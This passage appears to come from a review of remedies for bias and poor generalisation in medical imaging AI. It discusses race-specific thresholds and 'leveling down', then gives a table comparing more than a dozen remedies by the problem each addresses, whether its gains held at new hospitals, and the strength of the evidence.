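To use a separate threshold for each racial group, staff would need each patient's race, which hospitals often do not record, and the categories are crude. A threshold chosen for Black patients in Boston might not suit Black patients in California, whose ages and illnesses differ. Equal error rates can also come from making the better-served group worse off, which *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* calls "leveling down". If a model detects 80% of cases in one group and 63% in another, raising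 the first group's threshold until it also detects 63% closes the gap without improving detection in either group.

When a recorded technical factor such as the X-ray view explains the gap, a hospital can set thresholds by that factor instead.

### The remedies compared

The table includes three remedies from earlier sections: changing the mix of patients, simulating other machines and setting thresholds by view.

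| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Did the gain hold at a new hospital? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation standards | Unknown patients, machines and sampling | Not tested | Expert agreement only |
| Ranking attributes with G-AUDIT | Shortcuts among recorded attributes | Not tested | Good for artefacts inserted in skin images, none for chest X-rays |
| Automated quality control | Printed text, inconsistent images, wrong headers | Text removal worked on outside data | Good for removing text, none for diagnosis |
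| Changing the mix of patients | Too few images of a group | Rarely tested | Moderate for very scarce groups, weak for others |
| Pooling hospitals | Unfamiliar patients and machines | Mixed | Good evidence that it can help or harm |
| Balancing prevalence between hospitals | Hospital used as a shortcut | Barely tested | Moderate |
| Reweighting or oversampling | A known, recorded shortcut | Fairness carried over in some cases | Good at the training hospital |
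| Worst-group optimisation | High error rates in one group | Fairness carried over in some cases | Moderate at the training hospital |
| Adversarial removal | Attributes encoded in the features | Smallest gaps elsewhere in one large study | Moderate |
| Feature separation | A known, recorded shortcut | Not tested | Moderate, with little gain over oversampling on chest X-rays |
| Simulating other machines | Unfamiliar machines | Yes, on six outside datasets | Moderate |
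| Editing X-rays with RoentMod | One finding used as a sign of another | Yes, mostly small gains | Weak to moderate, with no matched comparison |
| Local thresholds | Shifted scores | Must be set again at each hospital | Strong |
| Local fine-tuning | Unfamiliar images and labels | Applies only to the local hospital | Weak |
| Thresholds by view | Gaps caused by different mixes of views | Not established | Limited |
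| Thresholds by race | Unequal error rates | Likely to need resetting at each hospital | Equalises measured error rates by design, benefit to patients unproven |
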